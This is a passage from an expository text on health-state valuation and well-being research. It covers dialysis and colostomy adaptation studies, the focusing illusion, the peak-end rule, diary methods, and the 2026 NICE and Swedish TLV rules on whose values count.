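In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) measured feelings instead of trade-offs. They recruited 49 people in Michigan with kidney failure. Most had to spend about three hours, three times a week, on a machine that filtered their blood. The researchers matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a palmtop computer that beeped once at a random moment in every 90-minute or two-hour stretch of the day. Each time, they rated their mood just before the beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

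The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy participants 0.83. A difference this large could easily arise by chance, and the study would probably have detected one of 0.23 or more. At the end of the week, the healthy participants read a description of life on dialysis and estimated how much of their time they would spend in each mood if they were on dialysis themselves. Their estimates averaged −0.38. They put their own typical week at 0.67, so they expected dialysis to lower their mood by about 1.05 points, whereas the measured difference between the groups was 0.13.

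Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, and the most miserable might have refused. To check, the researchers gave a short questionnaire to most of those who declined. Those who completed it rated their average mood at 0.74, close to the participants' 0.70, although a single rating is a cruder measure than a week of prompted ratings. The researchers had also excluded 45 patients at the start, including people who were blind or deaf or had dementia, so the sample underrepresents patients with several serious conditions at once.

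A weekly average also hides bad days. *Diurnal and Daily Symptom Variation in Patients with End Stage Kidney Disease* reports that patients have more symptoms on dialysis days than on other days. This is compatible with a normal average mood, because patients were beeped on both kinds of day. It suggests that healthy people who imagine dialysis may be thinking only of the treatment sessions.

Patients can have a nearly normal mood and still consider dialysis harmful. In a 1978 study that Riis and colleagues cite, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at only 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the public guessed even lower, at 0.39. Riis and colleagues also acknowledge that people care about achievement, meaning and identity as well as mood. Their study shows an error in predicted utility, but it doesn't show how much of the public's low decision utility for dialysis would disappear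 if people predicted their moods correctly.

### Incomplete descriptions and misplaced attention

The EQ-5D describes a state of health in five short phrases, from which readers imagine different lives. Brazier and colleagues mention a patient with a spinal cord injury who took "walking" in a question to mean "wheeling", or getting around. A healthy reader of the same phrase would probably imagine someone who couldn't go anywhere. The meta-analysis in Peeters offers some support for this explanation. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations when the description named the illness and 0.46 when it didn't, though only three studies left the name out.

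But a better description would not have improved the healthy participants' predictions much in the dialysis study. The patients read the same description and estimated a mood of 0.63 for it, close to the 0.61 they estimated for their own typical week. The description evidently matched their lives, and the healthy participants who read it still expected to be miserable.

People's predictions may depend more on what they attend to than on what they are told. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) use the term *focusing illusion* for people's tendency to overrate the effect of whatever they have been asked to think about. They surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the American Midwest and two in southern California. Some students rated their satisfaction with their own lives, from −5 to 5, and others predicted how a similar student at another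 university would answer. After adjustment for differences such as ethnicity, overall satisfaction in the two regions was within 0.01 of a point. But Midwesterners expected Californians to be 0.57 points more satisfied than people in the Midwest, and Californians expected them to be 0.64 points more satisfied.

The students were right that Californians enjoy their weather more, but they wrongly expected the weather to have much effect on overall life satisfaction. California's predicted advantage disappeared when Schkade and Kahneman adjusted for how much students expected people in each region to like the winter weather. The same happened with cultural opportunities, another obvious difference between the regions. The error was modest for an eleven-point scale, but the students were comparing two ordinary student lives, and blindness or paralysis would probably draw far more attention than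 a difference in weather or culture.

In a smaller survey of 119 students, Schkade and Kahneman asked how often paraplegics are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known a paraplegic estimated that paraplegics are in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32% of the time. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20% bad and 53% good. This fits the focusing explanation, because friends see someone eating lunch and gossiping as well as coping with a wheelchair. But friends may also know more about how people adapt.

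The evidence that focusing explains the gap in health values is weaker. The California study shows that the illusion exists, but not that it accounts for most of the error about dialysis or blindness. Riis and colleagues cite two earlier studies, led by Peter Ubel and Jonathan Baron, whose results make focusing a less plausible cause of the gap.

People asked to imagine being ill may also imagine becoming ill instead. Someone newly paralysed spends much of the first few weeks responding to the change, and a healthy person who imagines those weeks will exaggerate the effect over ten years. Dialysis patients may make the reverse mistake. They estimated that their mood would have been 1.16 if they had never had kidney disease, well above the 0.83 that healthy people reported. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients were imagining the joy of recovery, which people who have always been healthy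 do not feel.

### Adaptation that people fail to foresee

*Adaptation* is the change in feelings, skills, activities or goals that follows a lasting change in circumstances. Brazier and colleagues give the examples of a person who learns to use a walking stick, or who gives up football for a sport that is easier on the knees. People may also change their view of what matters in life, or expect less of themselves. In *Hedonic adaptation*, Frederick and Loewenstein (1999) use the title phrase for the emotional part of adaptation, in which feelings become less intense while the good or bad circumstances continue.

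The evidence of adaptation usually drawn from the dialysis study is indirect, because nobody measured the patients' moods when they first fell ill. Every patient had been on dialysis for at least three months, and many had been ill long before that. Their moods were unrelated to how many years they had been on dialysis, which could mean that they had adapted within the first few months or that dialysis had never affected their moods much.

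In *Happily hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) followed patients for six months after a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Patients with a permanent colostomy adapted over that time, but those with a temporary one did not. The researchers had predicted this result, which they call paradoxical because patients with a temporary colostomy have more to look forward to. A healthy person asked to value both conditions would probably rank the temporary colostomy as better.

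### Do patients and healthy people mean the same thing by "pleasant"?

Patients' reports could be misleading if illness changes the standard they judge by. A dialysis patient might call a day "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call the same day "slightly pleasant". Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008), in *Are they really that happy?*, describe this as a lingering concern about research on adaptation, which typically relies on self-reports. Similarly, an 80-year-old may rate her health as excellent because she compares it with the health of other people her age.

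Riis and colleagues say they cannot exclude this, but they doubt that it explains their result. If loose wording caused the gap, it should be smaller on scales with precisely defined points, but an earlier study by Baron and colleagues found that it was larger. In an early version of the work by Lacey and colleagues, the gap also remained on scales that leave no room for standards to shift. The time trade-off provides a further check, because its answers are in years and a year is the same length for everyone. The check is imperfect, since a person who has been ill for decades may have a modest idea of "full health" and so give up fewer years to get it.

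A shifted standard is not always easy to distinguish from a real improvement. If a former runner now enjoys a slow walk as much as she used to enjoy a race, she has adapted. If she enjoys the walk less but rates it as highly as she used to rate a race, only her use of the scale has changed. Brazier and colleagues note an argument that such shifts need not worry researchers because they are part of how people cope, but that argument works only when the person has adapted.

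### Mental illness, severe disability and missing respondents

The meta-analysis in Peeters left out studies of mental illness, so its finding that patients give higher values does not apply there. People with experience of mental illness may judge it more severely than the public does. Brazier and colleagues describe a comparison of 3,376 patients across eight conditions with 2,997 members of the public. Anxiety and depression lowered the patients' ratings more than the public's, while pain and poor mobility lowered them less. In *Patient versus general population health state valuations*, moderate anxiety or depression lowered values by 0.085 among people with low back pain and by 0.054 among the public.

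The Swedish results support a weaker conclusion, though they are often cited for the same one. In the Swedish set, severe anxiety or depression lowers the value of a health state more than any other problem does, but the reduction is smaller than in the British set, as it is for nearly every problem. Swedes who live with it give it more weight relative to other problems, but they do not give it a lower value than the British public does.

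Ludwig, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues surveyed 1,700 people with rheumatism or diabetes in Germany and Spain (*To What Extent Do Patient Preferences Differ From General Population Preferences?*). These patients cared more than the public about mobility, self-care and usual activities, and less about pain, anxiety and depression. However, they were choosing between descriptions of health states, and people don't learn what severe depression is like from having diabetes.

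The Happier Lives Institute argues that people probably undervalue the relief of both mental illness and chronic pain, because both are hard to imagine and resist adaptation. The surveys fit this better for mental illness than for pain. Severe pain lowered health ratings by only 0.090 in Sweden, although it was the most important dimension in a German survey of people's own health. Depression complicates this because it affects judgement. A severely depressed person may take a bleak view of any life she is asked to consider, including one in full health.

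Adaptation to severe disability also has limits. A household panel survey collects data from the same people every year, including some who become disabled between surveys. Using a British panel, the economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated in 2008 that people recover about half of the initial fall in life satisfaction after a moderate disability, and about 30% after a severe one. Panels improve on the dialysis study by comparing people with their earlier selves, but they measure life satisfaction, not mood. Frederick and Loewenstein's review of research on noise, imprisonment, bereavement and disability also describes circumstances that impede adaptation.

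The people in the worst health also rarely answer. In a Chinese survey of 120,709 people, fewer than 1% reported severe problems on any one dimension of health. Brazier and colleagues point out that very ill people may be unable to complete a trade-off task, and that it may be unethical to ask someone with a terminal illness to imagine full health followed by an earlier death. Even among people with the same diagnosis, those who suffer most may be the least willing to take part. Missing these people would make the values of those living in a severe state look higher than they are.

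The time trade-off task deters many people from answering. Burström, Teni and colleagues (2020) used a newer questionnaire, with five levels per dimension, in *Experience-Based Swedish TTO and VAS Value Sets for EQ-5D-5L Health States*. Of 25,867 respondents, 23,899 rated their health on a scale, but only 13,381 answered the time trade-off. Respondents reported 896 of the 3,125 possible health states.

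### Elections, break-ups and exam grades

Outside health, researchers can ask the same people before and after an event. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson have done much of this work on *affective forecasting*, the prediction of one's own feelings. They and their colleagues found that people overestimate how strongly they will react to events such as the end of a relationship, a refusal of tenure or an election defeat. This error is known as the *impact bias*. College football fans, for example, overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, largely because they expected to think about the game more than they did. People also fail to foresee how quickly they will come to terms with bad news.

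Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the usual procedure exaggerates people's errors in predicting their feelings. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how they will feel "in general" some time afterwards. Later, they ask how people feel in general, without mentioning the event. Because people have just imagined the event, they may take the first question to be about how they will feel when thinking about it. If so, their predictions and later reports are about different feelings.

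To test this, Levine and colleagues surveyed students three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election and again one to three days after it. Some students predicted how happy they would feel in general, and later reported how happy they felt. Others did the same for their happiness about Barack Obama's victory. Students overestimated their general feelings but accurately predicted their feelings about the result. In a related experiment about exam grades, most students misread the general question as a question about the grade. When the researchers clarified the question, the predictions became more moderate.

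They then combined 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. The average overestimate was 0.55 standard deviations, but it depended on the question:

| How researchers asked about the actual feeling | Average overestimate (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| In general, after a delay | 0.80 |
| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 |
| In general, immediately | 0.16 |
| About the event, immediately | −0.01 |

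Only the first figure differs reliably from zero. The second has a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.78, which is too wide to show that people were accurate.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, reject Levine and colleagues' analysis. They object that it leaves out many studies that contradict its conclusion, classifies the question types badly, averages over conditions designed to produce opposite effects, and codes some studies wrongly. The dialysis study shows how much such choices matter. Levine and colleagues list it with an overestimate of 0.15, although the healthy participants misjudged the patients' mood by 1.7 standard deviations. The smaller figure presumably reflects how well participants predicted their own ordinary week, not how well they could imagine being on dialysis.

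Both sides accept that people often overestimate how much an event will affect their general feelings later on, and this is the prediction that matters for a lasting illness. The criticism is also weaker against the dialysis study than against many others. Its healthy participants estimated how much of a week they would spend in each mood, which is hard to mistake for a question about how they would feel while thinking about dialysis.

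People can have strong, lasting feelings about an event even when their everyday mood is unchanged. In a study that Levine and colleagues describe, people recorded their emotions in electronic diaries a few months before and a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their everyday emotions were no different after the attacks, but they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when asked about the attacks themselves. A prediction of lasting distress would have been right about people's feelings toward the attacks but wrong about their everyday mood.

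### When the direction of the error is unknown

People are probably too pessimistic about what their mood would be in a stable physical condition that left them able to work, see friends and enjoy themselves. In the dialysis study, the error was about one point on a scale from −2 to 2, but the study covered only one condition and 49 patients. The corresponding error in health values is less certain, with estimates from zero to about a quarter of the distance between being dead and full health. The public may be too optimistic about life with mental illness. Evidence about stable conditions is a poor guide to conditions that keep getting worse, since people may have to adapt repeatedly.

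The same group of people can make errors in different directions. The table compares the students' predictions with what residents said about their own lives. A positive number means California scored higher.

| | Residents' own ratings | Midwesterners' predictions | Californians' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter weather | +4.03 | +4.42 | +3.07 |
| Cultural opportunities | +0.10 | +1.27 | +2.12 |
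| Personal safety | +0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

Students in both regions were roughly right about winter, imagined a cultural advantage that residents did not report, and got the difference in safety backwards. Schkade and Kahneman could not have identified these errors from the predictions alone. They found them because they had also asked the residents.

They originally wanted to know how accurately people can predict the effect of a changed climate on future generations, who cannot yet be asked. They suspected that people would exaggerate the harm to well-being by underestimating how far those generations would adapt. This is a reasonable extrapolation from students and paraplegics, but it assumes that people can adapt to a changed climate. The students in the Midwest had winter every year and were still unhappy with the weather.

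## Should experience be measured as it happens or as it is remembered?

The dialysis patients rated their moods at random moments during a week. They might have answered differently if the researchers had asked them on the last day how good the week had been. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, attribute the two kinds of answer to an "experiencing self", which lives through each moment, and a "remembering self", which evaluates those moments afterwards. By a common estimate, a moment lasts up to three seconds, so a waking day contains about 20,000 of them, and people forget nearly all of them. The choice of measure matters because the two can rank the same pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

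### Adding up the moments

In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continuously record how much pleasure a person felt. The person's happiness over an hour would be the area between the machine's curve and the zero line. Kahneman and colleagues turned this idea into a formal theory in 1997. If u(t) is how good or bad moment t feels, the total utility of an episode that lasts from 0 to T is

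total utility = ∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt.

The function v converts ratings into amounts that can be added together. This conversion is necessary because a pain rated 8 may not be twice as bad as a pain rated 4. Intensities can be compared using time. If five minutes of a strong pain are as bad as ten minutes of a mild one, then each minute of the strong pain counts twice as much. QALYs use the same reasoning, with years in place of minutes.

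The theory starts from three conditions that any sensible judgement of an episode should meet:

- Adding a period that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged.
- Making a moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a better part raises the total, whatever comes before or after it.

Kahneman and colleagues prove that, given some technical assumptions, a ranking of episodes meets these conditions if and only if it agrees with the formula. Neither the order of the moments nor their date then affects the total, so an hour of a given pain counts the same this year as in ten years. A person making a decision may care more about this year, but total utility is not a judgement made from any particular date.

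Kahneman and Riis argue that the claim about order holds even though earlier events can change how later ones feel. A game of tennis is less fun straight after a rich lunch, but the ratings taken during the game already include that effect. Similarly, graduation day can add more to a life than an ordinary day because people look forward to it and remember it, but the theory counts those pleasures on the days when people feel them.

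This answer requires ratings that capture everything that affects how a moment feels and that mean the same thing at different times and for different people. In his later lecture, Kahneman calls the conditions for adding up ratings "very stringent". The 1997 article concedes that one scale probably cannot cover a person's experiences both as a baby and as an adult.

### Cold water and colonoscopies

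It is hard to deny that extra pain makes a painful episode worse, even if one rejects the full theory, yet people sometimes choose the episode with more pain. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, 1993) first reported an experiment in which participants held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half did the short trial first. Later, participants chose which trial to repeat.

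Kahneman and colleagues reported that 69% of the 32 participants chose the longer trial. Everyone had continuously recorded their pain on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 people, pain fell noticeably during the extra 30 seconds, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4, and 17 of these 21 chose the longer trial. Only five of the other 11 did. In a second experiment, 37 new participants did not record their pain, and 65% chose the longer trial.

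The researchers explain this with the *peak-end rule*, under which people judge a past episode by the average of its most intense moment and its last moments. In a simpler, invented case, the pain is 8 for the first 60 seconds and 6 for the next 30.

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain | 8 × 60 = 480 | 480 + 6 × 30 = 660 |
| Average of peak and end | (8 + 8)/2 = 8 | (8 + 6)/2 = 7 |

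The longer trial contains more pain but leaves a milder memory. The rule does not include the length of an episode, and psychologists call this insensitivity to length *duration neglect*.

Most participants remembered how long the trials were well enough to answer a question about it correctly. They also wanted to avoid pain, since they all pulled their hands out as soon as they were allowed to. When people see hypothetical records of a short and a long trial side by side, they almost always pick the one with less pain. They make the wrong choice when they judge each episode separately. This is good evidence that choosing the longer trial is a mistake by people's own standards.

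Repetition does not seem to correct this error. In a similar experiment, participants heard an unpleasant noise for ten seconds, or the same noise followed by four seconds of a quieter one. They tended to prefer the longer version, and continued to do so over ten decisions. This result is hard to reconcile with Plott's view that people discover their true preferences through practice, because these participants learned from misleading memories.

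Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier found the same pattern in a Toronto hospital. Patients rated their pain every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible instrument. One patient's examination lasted eight minutes and ended in severe pain. Another's lasted 22 minutes and ended gently, although he spent more time in pain at every level of intensity. The patient with the shorter examination remembered it as worse. The examinations averaged 23 minutes and varied widely, but their length had a correlation of only 0.03 with patients' later ratings, compared with 0.67 for the average of the pain at its peak and at the end. Doctors' opinions on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to the length of the examination.

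Redelmeier and Kahneman then ran a randomized trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, the doctor left the instrument in place for about a minute after finishing the examination. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before. Patients were not told about the extra minute, and those who had it gave the whole procedure better ratings. The researchers wanted to find out whether a milder memory would make people more willing to have another colonoscopy.

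The extra minute may not have harmed these patients. Read (2024) mentions in *Back to Kahneman* that he had a painful colonoscopy as a doctoral student and still doubles up in fear when he recalls it. Those later moments of fear are experiences too. If a minute of discomfort prevents many of them, it raises total utility, even under the 1997 theory. The researchers would have had to keep measuring long after the patients went home to know whether the extra minute had this effect.

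### How well does the peak-end rule predict memories?

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 estimates of how well the peak-end rule predicts people's judgements of past experiences. The average correlation was 0.58 (margin of error 0.49 to 0.66), so the peak and end account for about a third of the variation in those judgements. The length of the experience had essentially no effect on them.

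However, the average of all the moments predicted people's judgements about as well as the peak and end did. The cold-water experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. In the invented example, average pain falls from 8 in the short trial to 660/90 = 7.3 in the long one, so someone who remembered the average would also choose the long trial. The evidence for duration neglect is therefore stronger than the evidence that people give extra weight to peaks and endings when they remember an experience.

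Duration neglect may also be weaker outside the laboratory. Kahneman and colleagues warn that their early experiments used short episodes in which people were passive, and that none mixed pleasure with pain. Someone who has been ill for a year has had to cancel plans, miss work and explain herself to friends, and she is unlikely to treat the year as if it had been a week. The researchers suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, so that the calculation includes its length.

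### Life with a colostomy, during and after

Memories of an illness can differ greatly from reports made during it. A 2006 study by some of the researchers who later compared temporary and permanent colostomies looked at three groups: people who had a colostomy, people whose colostomy had been reversed, and people who had never had one. As Kahneman describes the results, the groups' current moods differed little, if at all, but the former patients remembered their time with a colostomy as terrible. Current patients also misremembered, believing they had been much happier before the operation than healthy people say they are.

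The time trade-off produced a similar split. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility in public policy* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) reports that the median current patient would give up 18 months of a remaining ten years to live without a colostomy, which gives life with a colostomy a value of 102/120 = 0.85. Kahneman says that the loss was twice as large among former patients, which would put their value at about 0.7. Both groups have lived with a colostomy, so asking "people with experience" does not produce a single answer.

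Kahneman's explanation is that people judge a state as a change from their current one. A former patient thinks of a colostomy as a loss of health, whereas a current patient is used to it. Alternatively, the former patients may have remembered correctly. Only people with a reversible colostomy can become former patients, and Smith and colleagues found that patients with a temporary colostomy did not adapt over six months. So the former patients may have been unhappier while they had colostomies than the current patients in the study were. To find out, researchers would have to record people's moods before the reversal and ask the same people to recall them afterwards.

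### Beepers, diaries and satisfaction with life

The random prompts in the dialysis study are an example of *experience sampling*, the closest practical substitute for Edgeworth's machine because people don't have to remember or summarize anything. But it is expensive and a nuisance for participants, and Loewenstein and Ubel point out that it can miss brief but important feelings. Years after a death in the family, grief may come in short spikes that random prompts would seldom catch and that barely change a person's average mood.

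Researchers designed the *day reconstruction method* to get similar information more cheaply. Participants write a short diary of the previous day, divided into episodes. For each episode, they report when it began and ended, what they were doing, who was with them and how strongly they felt each emotion on a list. Going through the day in order helps people recall specific feelings instead of their general opinions about, say, commuting. *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (Kahneman, 2004) reports that results from 909 employed women closely matched established findings from experience sampling.

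Kahneman and Riis describe diary results for 1,018 working women in Texas. On a scale from 0 to 6, the women's average enjoyment was 4.68 when they socialized with friends, 2.97 when they commuted alone and 2.15 when their boss was the only person they were dealing with. Because the diaries record time as well as feelings, researchers can see why a large change in a woman's life may barely affect how she feels on an average day. For example, American women with a partner spend less time alone than other women (15% of their time against 28%), and people generally dislike being alone. But women with a partner also spend less time with friends and relatives outside the household (3% against 16%) and more on chores (31% against 23%).

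Researchers can summarize the diaries with the *U-index*, the share of time in which a person's strongest negative feeling is more intense than her strongest positive one. It was about 18% for American women and 14% in Denmark. The index works even if two people mean different things by a rating of 4, as long as each uses the scale consistently for her own good and bad feelings. However, it counts mild irritation and agony equally.

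Most research on well-being asks people how satisfied they are with their lives instead of using either method. This is quick and lets people include anything they care about, but their answers are not closely related to their daily experience. In the Texas study, women's life satisfaction had a correlation of 0.38 with how they had felt during the day. Divorced women were slightly less satisfied with their lives than married women but reported slightly better moods.

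Answers about life satisfaction can also depend on things that have little to do with a person's life. People report more satisfaction on sunny days, or after finding a coin on a photocopier. National habits in answering such questions may also matter. The French report less satisfaction than Americans by about half a standard deviation, as large as the gap between employed and unemployed Americans. Kahneman and Riis doubt that French lives are so much worse, because the French also rate their health lower than Americans do, yet live three years longer. Across eighteen rich Western countries, average life satisfaction closely follows how healthy people say they are, but self-rated health has no relation to how long people live.

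### Turning life satisfaction into money

Economists can use these answers to put a price on things that nobody buys, without asking anyone to name one. They estimate how life satisfaction varies with income and with the outcome they want to price, holding other circumstances constant. Then they calculate how much extra income would offset the outcome's effect on life satisfaction. Loewenstein and Ubel cite a study of airport noise as an example.

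Suppose that noise lowers life satisfaction by d points on a scale from 0 to 10, and that satisfaction rises by b points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of income. (Using the logarithm means that an extra $1,000 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one.) For a household with income Y, the compensation C has to satisfy

b × ln(Y + C) − d = b × ln(Y), so C = Y × (e^(d/b) − 1).

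With invented values of d = 0.1, b = 0.5 and Y = $30,000, the compensation is 30,000 × (e^0.2 − 1), or about $6,600 a year. The most the household could pay to remove the noise without becoming less satisfied is Y × (1 − e^(−d/b)), or about $5,400. These figures correspond to willingness to accept and willingness to pay, although no respondent has stated either.

The method avoids some problems of stated preference surveys. Respondents don't have to imagine life under a flight path, and because the question doesn't mention noise, it doesn't lead them to focus on it. But the result depends heavily on b, which is hard to estimate. If b were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the compensation would rise from $6,600 to about $14,800. Cheerful people may earn more because they are cheerful, and people who don't mind noise may choose to live near airports. Cheaper housing might already have compensated residents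 for part of the noise, in which case the method would measure only what is left.

In principle, one could use mood instead of life satisfaction in the same formula, but income is even more weakly related to mood. Among the Texan women, income had a correlation of 0.20 with life satisfaction and only 0.05 with enjoyment during the day. With a small b, the formula would assign an enormous sum to almost any unpleasant condition.

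### Can experience be the standard for policy?

Kahneman argues for using experienced utility in policy on the grounds that people make errors in their predictions, such as the focusing illusion and the failure to foresee adaptation. People also tend to judge an outcome by the moment of gaining or losing something, rather than by what life is like with or without it. This could explain some inconsistencies in stated preferences, such as sellers demanding far more for a mug than buyers will pay. Measuring how people feel once they live with an outcome avoids relying on predictions. Dolan and Kahneman apply the argument to valuing health.

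The argument is strongest for conditions such as chronic pain, depression and loud noise, which Kahneman says people find hard to ignore and therefore hard to adapt to. He calculates that the 10% of people who suffer most account for almost 40% of all the unpleasant time in the population. A government that wanted to reduce suffering should therefore probably begin with mental illness and chronic pain. Abolishing commuting would lower the U-index, the share of time that is unpleasant, only from 18% to about 16.5%, although he would consider that a major achievement too.

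Measures of experience can also identify purchases that bring less pleasure than people think. In a study by Jing Xu and Norbert Schwarz, Americans with more valuable cars said they got more pleasure from them, but the car's value was unrelated to how much they had enjoyed their commute that morning. People get pleasure from an expensive car when they think about it, and most drivers think about other things on their way to work.

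The argument is much weaker for the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Few Americans think about Prince William Sound on an ordinary day, so the deaths of its seabirds probably had no measurable effect on the average American's mood. Under a standard based on human experience, the public's loss of passive-use value would be close to zero. Anyone who thinks people can lose something they care about without feeling worse day to day has to reject that result.

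Loewenstein and Ubel raise a similar objection about disability. If people with paraplegia have nearly normal moods, a policy based on mood would give little weight to preventing spinal injuries. Yet patients say they would make large sacrifices to recover. Besides the colostomy patients who would give up 15% of their remaining lives, Loewenstein and Ubel cite a 1976 study in which many dialysis patients said they would give up more than half of theirs.

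Kahneman could answer that patients' trade-offs also rest on bad predictions. The dialysis patients, for example, thought that without kidney disease they would have been much happier than healthy people actually are, so their willingness to give up years of life for good health might show only that they overestimate how happy it would make them. To rule this out, researchers need to know both what people would choose and how happy they expect each choice to make them.

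In surveys published in 2012, the economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues gave people pairs of hypothetical options and asked which they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. The two answers usually agreed, but some people chose the option they expected to be worse for their well-being. Their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness helped to explain these choices. Mistaken predictions cannot explain them, because these people were choosing against their own predictions. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the general agreement between the answers suggests that expected well-being still matters a great deal.

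Another objection is that reporting a feeling requires no trade-off. A patient who answers a time trade-off question has to weigh her bowel function against months of life, if only in her imagination, but she gives up nothing when she rates her afternoon as 4 out of 6. This would be a serious problem if people knew that governments spent money according to their ratings. Residents near an airport could get a quieter flight path by exaggerating their misery. Carson's argument that respondents have a reason to be honest would not apply, because the residents would influence the decision without paying for it.

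Some evidence suggests that patients don't distort their answers when they have nothing to gain. Loewenstein, Ubel and others telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. They told half that the call came from the clinic that treated them and half that it came from university researchers surveying people in the area. The two groups reported the same average satisfaction, so the patients were probably not overstating their satisfaction to the clinic.

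### Endings, life stories and memories

People may also care about the shape of a life, which adding up its moments leaves out. In a 2004 study by Loewenstein and colleagues, participants read about patients who died at 70 after 30 days in intensive care. One patient was in pain, had no control over her surroundings or treatment, and had no support for her family. Other patients fared better in one or all of these respects. Participants shortened each better-treated patient's life until it seemed as good as the first patient's. Three-quarters gave up some healthy life in at least one case. The median amount given up was over seven months for a single improvement and 8.3 months for all four, although the improvements lasted only one month.

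Loewenstein and Ubel take this as evidence against adding up moments. The 1997 theory can still accommodate the result if a terrible month of dying is bad enough to cancel out eight good months. That might be true of severe pain, but it's less plausible for having no say in one's treatment. A defender could also reply that the participants were neglecting duration. They may have pictured one vivid deathbed scene and ignored how short the month was compared with the life before it. The same answers could therefore reflect a considered view about dying well or the mistake people make with cold water. The side-by-side comparison that exposed the cold-water mistake has no equivalent here, because people don't agree in advance on which life is better.

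Read challenges the theory on its own terms by asking when experienced utility is a justified measure of an episode. The ratings would have to capture everything a person feels, yet a colonoscopy patient who rates only her pain may also feel fear and hope. The episode would also have to contribute the same amount to any life it was placed in, without changing what happens in the rest of that life. Read says he could not think of an episode that meets this condition. He provisionally concludes that the theory may apply to very few cases, or none, unless someone measures an entire life.

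This test is too strict for many practical purposes. If two painkillers have similar after-effects, a record of patients' pain over a week is good evidence about which to use, even though that week somewhat influences their later years. The objection has more force when the outcome changes what people do afterwards, as a disability or the loss of an occupation usually does. It also helps explain why people may reasonably refuse to judge a life by its average mood. Read gives the example of Vincent van Gogh, at least as legend portrays him, who might have preferred his life of unrewarded struggle to a happy and unremarkable one.

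Even inaccurate memories matter in practice, because people use them to decide what to do next. Kahneman and Riis describe a study of holidays in which the enjoyment people recalled differed substantially from what they had reported at the time. Their desire to repeat the holiday depended on the enjoyment they recalled. A hospital that wants patients to return for screening therefore has to consider both how much the procedure hurts and how patients will remember it.

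Kahneman once believed that total experienced utility was the right measure of well-being and that people who judged by peaks and endings were wrong. By his 2007 lecture, he had given up this position as untenable. He now thought that both the experience of living and people's satisfaction with their lives matter, that researchers should measure them separately, and that policymakers have to decide how much weight each deserves. He offered no general rule for setting these weights, but Kahneman and Riis suggest that they depend on the decision. For comparing countries, they would rely on experience, because differences in satisfaction may reflect only how readily people complain. In the politics of a single country, they think dissatisfaction could matter more than mood, because social movements begin when dissatisfied people agree on what is to blame and what to do about it.

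## Whose values should count when the public and people with experience disagree?

In 2026, two health agencies adopted new rules for valuing states of health, one relying on the public and the other on patients. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund. On 27 August it confirmed that it would adopt a new British value set for the EQ-5D questionnaire, as Lamb reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026), an article for the drug industry's trade association. The new set comes from members of the public judging descriptions of health. In Sweden, TLV, the agency that decides which medicines the state subsidizes, began applying new guidelines on 1 October. Its *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026) requires the values used to calculate quality-adjusted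 life years (QALYs) to start from patients' answers about how they experience their own health.

In practice, the two rules are closer than this suggests. Both agencies accept questionnaires that patients fill in about their own health, but they differ on who decides how bad the reported problems are. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) leaves that to a representative sample of the British population, who must choose between health states instead of just rating them. TLV allows companies to put a time trade-off, a standard gamble or a rating scale directly to patients, but it also accepts a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D if the company declares which value set it used. The relevant paragraph of TLV's guidance doesn't specify whose values the set must contain, so a Swedish patient could report severe pain and the general public could decide how bad that pain is.

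TLV's older guidelines were more definite. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, quote them as preferring values from "persons in the health condition in question" to average values from a population judging a description. The guidelines gave the public's EQ-5D values as an example of such averages. The 2026 paragraph on QALY values does not repeat this preference. A company could apparently comply with that paragraph by using either the Swedish experience-based values or a set like the British one, although the two give very different figures for severe illness.

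### What the choice changes

Suppose that the public values a chronic condition at 0.5 and people who have it value it at 0.8 (invented figures). One treatment cures the condition for ten years. Another gives people who would otherwise have died ten more years of life with the condition.

| | Using the public's value (0.5) | Using patients' value (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year cure | 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 QALYs | 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 QALYs |
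| Ten extra years with the condition | 10 × 0.5 = 5 QALYs | 10 × 0.8 = 8 QALYs |

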